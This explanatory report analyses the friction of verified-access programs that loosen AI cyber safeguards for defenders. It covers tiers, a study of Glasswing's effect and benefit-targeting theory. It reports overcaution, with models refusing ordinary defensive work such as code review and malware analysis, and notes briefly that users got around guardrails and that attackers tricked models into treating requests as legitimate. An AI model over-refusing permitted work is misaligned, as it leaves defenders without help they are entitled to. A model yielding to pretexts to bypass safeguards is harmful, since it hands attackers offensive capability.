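# Friction costs of access safeguards for legitimate cyber defenders

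## How verified access for cyber defenders works

In a verified access program, an AI developer loosens the cyber safeguards on its models for users who pass checks. The two main examples in late 2026 are the Cyber Verification Program from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Daybreak from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both are for defenders, meaning people who do authorized work to protect systems, including researchers who attack software to get it fixed.

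To pass the checks, defenders may have to wait for a reviewer, send in a passport, buy a hardware key or let the developer store what they type. These burdens are called friction, and if they are heavy enough, a defender who qualifies for access will go without it. The same checks keep strong cyber abilities away from attackers, so a developer has to decide how much defensive work to give up for that protection.

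### Why developers restrict cyber abilities

A company that finds a hundred flaws in its own product can rarely fix them all at once, so its engineers want to know which ones an outsider could use. The surest way to find out is to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. The engineers can then patch the exploitable flaws first and rerun the exploits to check whether the patches work. An attacker can ask a model for the same code in the same words.

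Some cybersecurity requests are dual-use, meaning they would help a defender and an attacker in the same way. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which can come before a patch or a break-in. The AI developer has to guess the intent from the wording of the request.

The ambiguity mattered less when models were weak at cyber work. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, citing the company's new Claude Mythos Preview as evidence. Without filters, anyone with an account on such a model could use that skill. Developers therefore block dual-use requests by default, including those from defenders. Safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding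 the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI's commercial models have filters with a similar effect, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, users still don't need approval for everyday secure coding, such as reviewing code, patching known issues or triaging security alerts.

Developers train the model to decline some requests, and they also run classifiers, automated filters that scan the traffic. OpenAI tells users that the model may decline to help or a system message may block, slow or reroute the request. Rerouting can be puzzling at first. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes a coding session on 26 September in which a classifier labeled the work "cyber", Claude Opus 5.5 stopped mid-answer and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. The classifiers scan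 everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user did not type can trigger them. All of these outcomes, including the downgrade to a weaker model, are refusals.

### From differential access to the programs of 2026

Blocking everyone equally leaves defenders who follow the rules without access, while attackers can steal a model or use an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. A state can also build its own. In 2025, policy researchers proposed an approach called differential access, in which developers shape access to strong cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. They argued that developers looked at the harm a capability could do but seldom asked which defenders could safely have it.

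The researchers set out three approaches, which grow more restrictive as the model grows more dangerous:

- Promote Access: the developer releases low-risk capabilities widely and pushes defenders to adopt them, for example with early access or subsidies.
- Manage Access: the developer sorts users into tiers, checks who they are and unlocks more for those it trusts more.
- Deny by Default: the developer keeps the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a criminal group the reach of a state, from everyone except a few selected defenders.

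To choose among them, a developer rates the model on a scale from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), using its highest score in any area of cyber work. The developer then considers how well each group of defenders could use and guard the model, and how much of society depends on that group. The researchers also warned that managed access brings administrative work that can slow legitimate defenders down, and that badly drawn tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor organizations. They cited water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities as attractive targets with little money for security.

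On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot version of managed access, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The pilot made access to stronger cyber abilities depend on checks of identity and trust. Researchers who needed still more permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only program.

Anthropic restricted access more tightly at first. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft and Apple, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. In a footnote, it promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose legitimate work the new filters would interrupt. That program began with a single level of access, and in August it still covered only the Opus and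 Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

In June, Anthropic opened Glasswing to 150 more organizations, some of them in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). That brought the total to about 200, but in *Expanding Project Glasswing* Anthropic said it expected that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would need the most advanced cyber tools. A program that vets members one at a time cannot easily grow a thousandfold, and much of the later argument about friction starts from this gap between membership and expected need.

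OpenAI launched Daybreak in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* judged it more open than Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos, though still gated. On 10 August OpenAI added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level with three tiers, included Mythos models in all of them and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had already pointed out that the two companies were gaining a say in which defenders get the best tools.

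### Who can get what

The table shows the tiers as Anthropic and OpenAI describe them in late 2026. Red teaming, which appears in both programs, means staging a realistic attack on an organization with its permission.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on any paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, triage and validation of flaws |
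| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations on Enterprise or API plans | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations on Enterprise or API plans, after a review in collaboration with the US government | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults applying as individuals, enterprises, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
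| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Fewer refusals on newer models too, plus the specialized GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |

Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most operators of critical infrastructure, and running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access. Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data.

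For offensive work, moving from the lower access tier, Daybreak Blue, to the next tier, Red, matters far more than moving from no access to Blue. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI counted how often its models completed requests for exploit chains, authentication bypasses and similar material. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. Blue removed the filters around the model, but the model still declined such requests because of its training, so OpenAI had to train a separate version that declines less.

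Anthropic's tests showed a similar pattern. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 tasks in the CyScenarioBench evaluation. Without program access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks in Defense Access and none in Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Both companies ran their own tests, and OpenAI deliberately chose advanced offensive requests, so these results may greatly understate how much a malware analyst or an incident responder gains from the lower tiers.

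The gap affects individuals most, because neither company takes their applications for anything above the lower tier. In August OpenAI still described Red as open to approved individuals. Now a few individuals have it as exceptions, and nobody can apply for an exception. Anthropic lists bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in other companies' products in return for a reward, among the people Defense Access is for. That tier covers validating a flaw but not developing exploits, so a hunter who needs a working exploit to convince a skeptical vendor comes close to the limit of what it allows and may exceed it.

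Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs treat new models differently. Every Anthropic tier includes the company's strongest Claude models, and the tiers differ only in how much they reduce the safeguards. At OpenAI, the reduction also depends on the model. A user with only Blue access gets standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the same as someone who never applied, and has to use an older model to get fewer refusals.

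Both companies also limit approval to a team's own security work. A firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' behalf needs further approval for each service, while OpenAI sends such firms to a partner program.

Google runs a comparable program that looks more like Glasswing than Daybreak Blue. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot of a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners, and gave dual use as the reason for limiting it. The Fairwind Program followed in September. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes its members as a trusted group of Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, who get a cyber model and CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* mentions due diligence checks and restrictions on dual-use tasks.

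Google has also used Fairwind to control the timing of a release. On 1 October it offered Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted defenders, without guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). In November it opened a related model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). A staggered release gives defenders lead time, a period in which they have a capability that attackers do not yet have.

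### What counts as friction

Friction is the time, money and effort an eligible defender must spend, and the privacy or confidentiality they must give up, to get and keep access. In February, OpenAI used the word more loosely for the trouble that safety restrictions in general cause to good-faith work, which includes refusals. It helps to separate refusals, which happen while someone is using a model, from the friction of getting and keeping the access that avoids them, because a developer can reduce one while increasing the other. OpenAI does this openly in *Daybreak*, which offers more permissive tools "paired with stronger verification, scope controls, and oversight".

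The costs fall into four kinds.

- Waiting is the time between an application and a decision, for which Anthropic's targets run from two days to two weeks in the tiers that have one.
- Identity checks include the photo ID that individuals must show and the hardware security key that OpenAI requires of them.
- Caps and fixed costs cover limits on seats, evidence of past work, paid plans and the labor of setting everything up. They weigh most on small operators, organizations with few or no security staff that run systems others depend on.
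- Data retention conditions let the developer store what a user sends and receives, and sometimes have people review it.

The definition includes "keep" because some of these costs recur. An individual whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose Daybreak access and must then verify again. Mistaken rejections also create friction. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* said the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and under the current rules those applicants must wait seven days before reapplying.

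An eligibility bar is a rule that shuts users out no matter how much effort they make. For example, OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in some countries, and it tells researchers there that it cannot approve their accounts, though they can still use ChatGPT. Faster reviews and gentler privacy terms would not help these researchers, because only a change in the rule could give them access. They are also left out of coverage, which is the share of eligible defenders who have working access, so a program could reach high coverage while excluding whole countries.

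Anthropic does not accept individuals for Red Team Access. This rule is better described as a bar than as friction, even though a determined freelancer could eventually apply by registering a company, hiring another certified tester, waiting a year and submitting the remaining evidence. The freelancer would then be applying as a company, and individuals would still be excluded.

A penetration tester whose employer has been approved may still lack access because an administrator never switched it on. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default until an owner enables it for particular users or projects, and users of the Codex app must then also turn on a toggle. Anthropic's Enterprise and API customers face a similar step. Until the setup is finished, the tester keeps seeing the same refusals and may well conclude that the program is useless or that the work falls outside the tier. This is friction,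 because the organization is eligible and only a fixed amount of setup work remains. The problem is hard to see from outside because the developer has recorded an approval even though the tester has no working access.

The switch lets an employer limit the loosened safeguards to the staff who need them. On Anthropic's individual and Team plans, access turns on automatically after approval, and on a Team plan it applies to every user in the organization, whether or not they do security work.

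## What verified access is worth to a defender

The value of verified access is the difference between what a defender can do with it and what they can do with the best tool available without joining a program. Suppose a security team would fix ten serious flaws a month with access and seven with the tools open to everyone. Access lets that team fix three more flaws a month, and that gain is lost if the application process drives the team away. A team that would fix ten either way loses nothing by staying out.

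A verified access program can improve on what defenders could use without it by offering a stronger model than the public can use, as Project Glasswing did in April 2026, or a similar model with fewer refusals. Since 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the main attraction of its verified access has been fewer refusals. Fortune (2026) described Mythos 5, which Anthropic intended for a smaller group of institutions, as a version of Fable 5 without some of the safeguards.

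### What Glasswing members gained

In the first half of 2026, public models were well behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, gives scores from ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The public versions of the American models also restrict high-risk cyber requests, so ordinary customers may not get this level of performance from them.

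Mosk used the launch of Glasswing to estimate how this gap affected defenders. Mosk followed 13 firms that had Mythos Preview: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. For each firm, Mosk counted the flaws published in its products each month, mostly from the CVE list, a public catalog of disclosed flaws. The comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could have joined Glasswing.

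The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the members' disclosures after the launch and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms over the same months. The remainder is the effect of access, provided that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. For each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk estimated

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

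where N is the number of flaws published, and access is 1 for a member that has the model and 0 for everyone else. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect absorbs anything that happened to all firms at once. The estimate of β is 0.784. Since the outcome is a logarithm, this means that access multiplied disclosures by e^0.784, or about 2.2, which is a rise of about 120%. The average member had published 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the rise comes to about 36 more.

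Mosk also ran the calculation as if the launch had come a year earlier and found no effect. The two groups had not diverged significantly in the months before the launch partners got the model.

However, an American company deciding whether to apply for access is not choosing between Mythos and a Chinese model. Its outside option includes the public Claude models, which Chinese firms could not use either, so the 120% may mix the value of Mythos Preview with the value of Anthropic's other models. Mosk's alternative estimates show how much the answer depends on the comparison (the last two percentages are converted from the logarithmic estimates):

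| Comparison | Rise in members' disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | About 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About 90% |
| All Chinese firms, with a separate term for the period since Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | About 40% |

The last two rows are closer to the choice most defenders face, but both may be too low. The launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the separate term for Opus 4.6 probably captures some of the effect of Mythos. The comparison with non-Chinese firms covers only the first two months after the launch, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller than it was later. Mosk ended the comparison there because some of the comparison firms may have joined in the June expansion, whose members Anthropic did not name. Oracle,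 one of the comparison firms, went from about 28 published flaws a month before the launch to more than 700 from June to September.

The additional flaws included serious ones. The number of high-impact flaws, which do above-average damage when exploited, rose about two and a half times, and the number that an attacker could exploit over the network without an account roughly doubled. AI finds memory errors most easily because a crash confirms the error, but other kinds of flaw rose at least as much. The members do not seem to have been releasing a backlog, since the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

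It is less clear how many of these flaws the members found with Mythos. Published finds by their own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that the model produced new information. But those teams account for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outside the affected firm roughly tripled and account for about two fifths, and the remaining flaws have no known finder. Some of the outside finders may have worked for other Glasswing members, since the program also covered open-source software. But independent researchers had no access to the model, and more people may simply have been looking for flaws.

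Members fixed flaws as quickly as before. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor ships a fix. Mosk's estimates from those records rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but they cover only flaws that became public. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Outsiders cannot check undisclosed flaws, but if Anthropic's count is roughly right, members were finding flaws much faster than they could fix and publish them. A stronger model is worth less to a team that already has more confirmed flaws than it can fix.

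### Whether access reduced attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the members' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

The share of exploited flaws fell because members published many more flaws that attackers were not using, not because attackers exploited fewer. Both before and after the launch, members published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk calls the decline in the share suggestive. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

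Access may still prevent attacks later. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the exploits they used that summer, so defenders who found new flaws in April could not have stopped those attacks. No one could say that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did unless there were fewer zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the vendor discloses them. Members had only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within six months.

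The study also found an effect on outside researchers who never had the model. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams credited by vendors or other sources with a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, compared with researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies, and they were no less likely to stay active. The decline is small in absolute terms, about one fewer flaw every two years for a researcher who had worked mostly on members' products, and part of it may be a drift that began in 2025. If the shift is real, companies without access got extra help from outside researchers because members had access.

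### Large vendors and small operators

Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software producers as members, and even among them the results varied widely. Microsoft's published flaws rose from about 100 per month before the launch to about 590 from June to September, and Google's rose from 70 to about 670. The Linux Foundation's count hardly changed.

JPMorganChase, also a member, published no flaws at any point. A bank mostly runs software for its own use and has little reason to publish what it finds. It may have gained a great deal from Mythos Preview, for example by fixing its internal systems, but a count of public disclosures would not include those gains. The same goes for most small operators. A water utility that found a flaw in the software controlling its pumps would usually have to report it to the manufacturer and wait, since it could not change the code itself. The manufacturer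 can write the fix, so it has much more use for a model that finds flaws.

The members also had engineers to confirm what the model found, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. A hospital with one IT manager has neither, and a list of 200 possible flaws might only add to that person's workload. Small operators would probably use a model for other tasks, such as checking settings or working out what a suspicious file does. They can also benefit from a vendor's access without applying themselves, if they install the vendor's patches.

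Defenders also differ in what they can use without access. Lawfare reported in July that vulnerability researchers were getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models, even models less capable than the newest commercial ones. That helps experts, but a utility with no security staff is unlikely to set up such a model. The utility therefore has less to fall back on than a specialist does, but it would also get less out of Mythos. The value of access is the difference between what a defender can do with Mythos and what it can do without it, and Mosk's results do not show whether this difference is larger or smaller for the utility than for the specialist.

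Open-weight models are also improving. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, published in August by the security research group of a Glasswing launch partner, argues that they have closed most of the gap in reasoning that once made commercial restrictions worth tolerating. The ExploitBench scores do not support this for exploit writing, where GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results Mosk cites, found that the leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, access to any particular model loses much of its value within a year, and a defender who spends months getting approved misses the period when access is most valuable.

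### What defenders meet without access

For most defenders today, the benefit of a verified access program would be fewer refusals, so its value depends on how often public models refuse defensive work. Anthropic's October rules allow anyone to use its public models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code or to think through how someone might attack a system. Anthropic warns in the same rules that filters may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation.

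In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues measured refusals with requests from real defenders. They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. Every prompt served an authorized defensive purpose. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided the practical details as well as outright refusals. The rate varied a great deal with the task:

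| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways to attack a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models also refused prompts more often when they contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" (30.5%, compared with 11.2% of the rest). But refusals seem to depend on more than individual words. Campbell and colleagues trained one classifier to predict refusals from the presence of offensive terms and claims of authorization, and another from a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.572 and the second 0.827 at ranking refused prompts above answered ones. The models seem to have learned that certain subjects are close to harmful ones, and defenders can't avoid those subjects by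 choosing gentler words.

The models refused students more often when they said they were authorized to do the work. They refused 21.8% of prompts with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team", compared with 11.6% of prompts without one. When a prompt had both offensive terms and a claim of authorization, they refused half the time. Students might have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers rewrote prompts to remove the claim, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be luck, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, and the models may have learned to refuse more often when a prompt makes that claim. A verified access program addresses this problem because the developer checks the claim before the conversation starts.

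All three models in the study date from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Claude refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama, an open-weight model, 6.6%. Newer models understand context better, which should reduce refusals. But they are also far more capable of doing harm, and Anthropic has since added classifiers, both of which should increase refusals. The study's 12.2% refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to late 2026. The developers' tests of their access tiers don't provide a current rate either, because they used advanced offensive tasks.

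### The complaints of 2026

For the newest models, most of the evidence comes from people the filters blocked. Anthropic introduced real-time cyber classifiers with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. A few weeks later, AppSec Santa (2026) reported being blocked when asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about a worm that was targeting Claude Code. The developer who started *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, wrote that most prompts for a security app failed on Opus 4.8. Anthropic's form directed the developer to apply for access through Cursor, which did not yet have a way to apply. Anthropic now accepts applications through platforms that support its program.

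Complaints intensified when Fable 5 came out. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, collected first-day reactions. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo found that it refused ordinary code review. A request for secure code made the system switch to the older Opus 4.8, because the filter treated good engineering practice as cyber work. If that was typical, the filter discouraged programmers from asking for safer software.

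Suiche nevertheless defended the approach, arguing that a company releasing such a model should start with the strictest limits and relax them over time, because the alternative is to let dangerous requests through by accident. Anthropic had not commented on the criticism at that point, but it had given a similar reason in April. According to AppSec Santa, the company said that what it learned from the Opus 4.7 safeguards would help it work toward a broad release of models as capable as Mythos.

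Events in June gave Anthropic little reason to loosen the filters. The US government put export controls on Fable and Mythos, partly because of a report that users could get around the guardrails, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure measures how well the classifier stops attackers, and a classifier could reach it while also blocking many harmless requests.

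By late July the complaints covered OpenAI's filters too. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, reported that the models could refuse to analyze an exploit even when the researcher had the product owner's permission. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) cited Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, who pointed out that researchers can hardly tell whether a suspected flaw is unreachable in practice or depends on a rare configuration without trying to reproduce it. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said the company used commercial models mostly for reverse engineering and did its bug hunting and exploit writing on local systems, partly to keep its findings confidential. Better filters alone would therefore not bring that work back to commercial models.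 Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, thought the restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists toward Chinese open-weight models.

Both companies could answer that their verification programs exist for these people. The critics also do an unusual amount of offensive security work, and people whose requests go through have no reason to complain, so the reports are weak evidence of how often refusals happen. They do show which work the filters interrupt, including some that was supposed to be open to everyone. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer recounts asking Claude Code in November for easy security improvements to a product they were building. Claude Code found a problem with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the session. Anthropic's rules leave both finding and fixing such problems open to every user. The engineer also wanted to know whether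 published attack code would work against the product. That counts as exploit validation, and there the filter was closer to doing what Anthropic intended.

### Refusals after approval

Approval removes only some of the blocks. In an email dated 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told a successful applicant that dual-use work such as "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" would no longer be blocked by default. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a similar approval that still prohibited writing ransomware, though the restriction looked to Helton more like a suggestion than a firm control. Anthropic's current rules also prohibit, in every tier, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Few defenders need any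 of this, so the bans barely reduce the value of access.

Unintended refusals further reduce the value of verified access. Anthropic warns approved users that the model and its classifiers may still block some security work their tier allows, while the company tries to reduce false positives. In July, InternetUA reported complaints that verified users of the two companies' programs could send the same request on different days and get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal. These complaints predate Anthropic's three-tier program, but the warning applies to it.

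Unpredictable answers are a particular problem for a team that has built a model into its daily work. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, had to switch to one of them in July when its usual model refused to help investigate a break-in. Cisco Talos advises security teams to prepare for refusals by setting up a gateway that detects them and sends the blocked prompts to a less restricted model that the team controls. An approved team that follows this advice has to maintain and pay for both its verified access and the fallback model.

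## When checks separate defenders from attackers

Friction can be worth imposing if it burdens attackers more than defenders. A hospital's security analyst can send in a passport in a few minutes. A criminal who applies must either send a real passport, which gives investigators a name to look up, or find and buy a forged one. A developer that can't distinguish attackers from defenders by their prompts may therefore be able to do so by seeing who completes the application.

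### The sorting condition

Suppose access is worth v dollars a year more to someone than their best alternative, and passing the checks costs them c. They apply if v is greater than c. The checks sort people perfectly if c is below v for every defender and above v for every attacker. Both numbers differ from person to person, and the case for friction depends on c being much larger for attackers.

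The condition holds in this invented case. A consulting firm would earn an extra $20,000 with access and would spend $1,500 of staff time on the application. Access would save a hospital analyst $1,500 worth of work, and applying would cost $300. A small-time fraudster would make $2,000 with access but would have to pay $5,000 for a false identity and work history. The firm and the analyst would apply, and the fraudster would not.

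Suppose a volunteer who maintains a free software library in the evenings and a ransomware group also want access. Access is worth $400 to the volunteer, but gathering the evidence would take twelve evening hours, which the volunteer values at $50 each. That is $600 worth of time, so the volunteer drops out. The group expects to make an extra $200,000 with access and can set up a convincing front company for $30,000, so it applies and passes.

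If the developer made the checks seven times as burdensome for everyone, the group would stay away, but so would the analyst. Halving the current burden would work better, because the volunteer would apply and the fraudster would still stay out. The group would get in, as it does now.

The $400 also counts only the value of access to the volunteer. If thousands of products use the library, fixing a flaw in it protects people who will never pay the volunteer, while the ransomware group keeps what it steals. Requiring time or money for access therefore favors people who profit from it personally, and a lot of valuable defensive work pays badly.

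### Which attackers find the checks expensive

Verification makes it harder for attackers to pose as defenders. In recent AI-enabled breaches, attackers tricked models into treating their requests as legitimate defensive work, according to teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Anyone can type that claim into a prompt, but an impostor would find it much harder to support with ID and evidence of past work, and the developer's records of the account could later help convict them.

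That burden should matter most to attackers with little money or patience. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* compares them to the "script kiddies" of the 1990s, who broke into systems with other people's tools. AI lets many more people attack without any skill of their own, and few of them are likely to set up a front company. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. In that analysis, opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get a strong AI model, so they gain nearly all of its capability when a developer stops restricting it.

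State agencies and organized criminals can get around the checks by stealing the model or using a rival one. Commey points out that they can also train a copy on the model's answers or buy access through an intermediary. They may also be able to pass the checks. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish. The misuses they list include deceptive employment schemes, in which members of a hacking group apply for jobs to get inside the organization they are targeting. A group that can get hired this way can probably also get an application for model access approved.

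An older restriction on security tools mostly burdened honest people. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. The rule hindered researchers who shared vulnerabilities across borders or took part in international bug bounties, as Happe and colleagues recount. After protests from researchers and vendors, the US declined to implement it as written, and its scope later narrowed. People who intend to break the law rarely apply for an export license. Access checks are harder to ignore because an attacker has to get past them to use the gated model, but anyone satisfied with another model can still ignore them.

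### What happened when benefits became harder to claim

Governments face a similar problem when they hand out benefits, because they can't directly observe who is in need and they worry about impostors. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that it can help to make people go through an ordeal to qualify, meaning a burden that serves no other purpose. In their example, a benefit is worth 100 units of well-being to one person and 10 to another. If qualifying takes away 11 units, the first person still gains 89 and applies, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't apply.

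They also showed that a restriction can help the people it burdens. In another of their examples, a government wants to support a low earner, but if it pays too much, a high earner will work less and pose as a low earner. If there is no tight limit on the recipient's earnings, the government can pay at most 1.25 without tempting the high earner. If it makes the recipient earn less than they would like, posing becomes less attractive and the payment can rise to 1.575. The low earner's well-being rises from 3.454 to 3.500, despite the burden of the limit.

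That gain is small, but a developer could make the same argument. Without checks, it would have to keep its filters strict for everyone, so an approved defender may be better off with the checks. OpenAI's offer of more permissive tools in return for stronger verification follows this logic.

The theory works only if the restriction burdens impostors substantially more than it burdens the intended recipients. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a health program that pays only for patients who stay in a hospital. Most seriously ill people would want to be there anyway, so the rule doesn't burden them. A good check on defenders would work the same way. A penetration testing firm can attach its existing contracts and references, while an impostor has to invent them. A long form that asks only for things an impostor also has takes both of them the same amount of time, so it doesn't help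 tell them apart.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) tested a small application cost in 400 Indonesian villages. The government's cash program paid poor families an average of about $130 a year for six years. To decide who qualified, it used a test of about 30 easily observed characteristics, such as the type of roof or whether the family owned a motorbike. In 200 randomly chosen villages, officials visited households that seemed likely to be poor and enrolled those that passed. In the other 200, families had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the test. Applying cost them an average of about $1.70 in time and money.

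Poorer families were much more likely to make the trip. Among households at the 5th percentile of consumption per person, 61% applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. Recipients in these villages consumed 21% less per person than recipients in the villages with automatic enrollment. The difference shrinks to 11%, and is no longer statistically significant, when the researchers compare villages within the same small area. In a larger follow-up sample of recipients, it was 18 to 19% with both comparisons. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% got the benefit where families had to apply, compared with 7% under automatic enrollment.

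Making the application harder did not improve the selection. The researchers randomly placed some registration sites about 1.9 kilometers from people's homes and others about 0.3 kilometers away. The nearer sites drew 15% more applicants, with no detectable difference between rich and poor. Requiring both spouses to attend had no significant effect, perhaps because more than a quarter of applicants brought a letter excusing one spouse.

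The researchers' model suggests why a small burden worked and a larger one added nothing. Better-off families stayed home mainly because they expected to fail the asset test, so almost any burden deterred them. The trip sorted people well because a decent test followed it.

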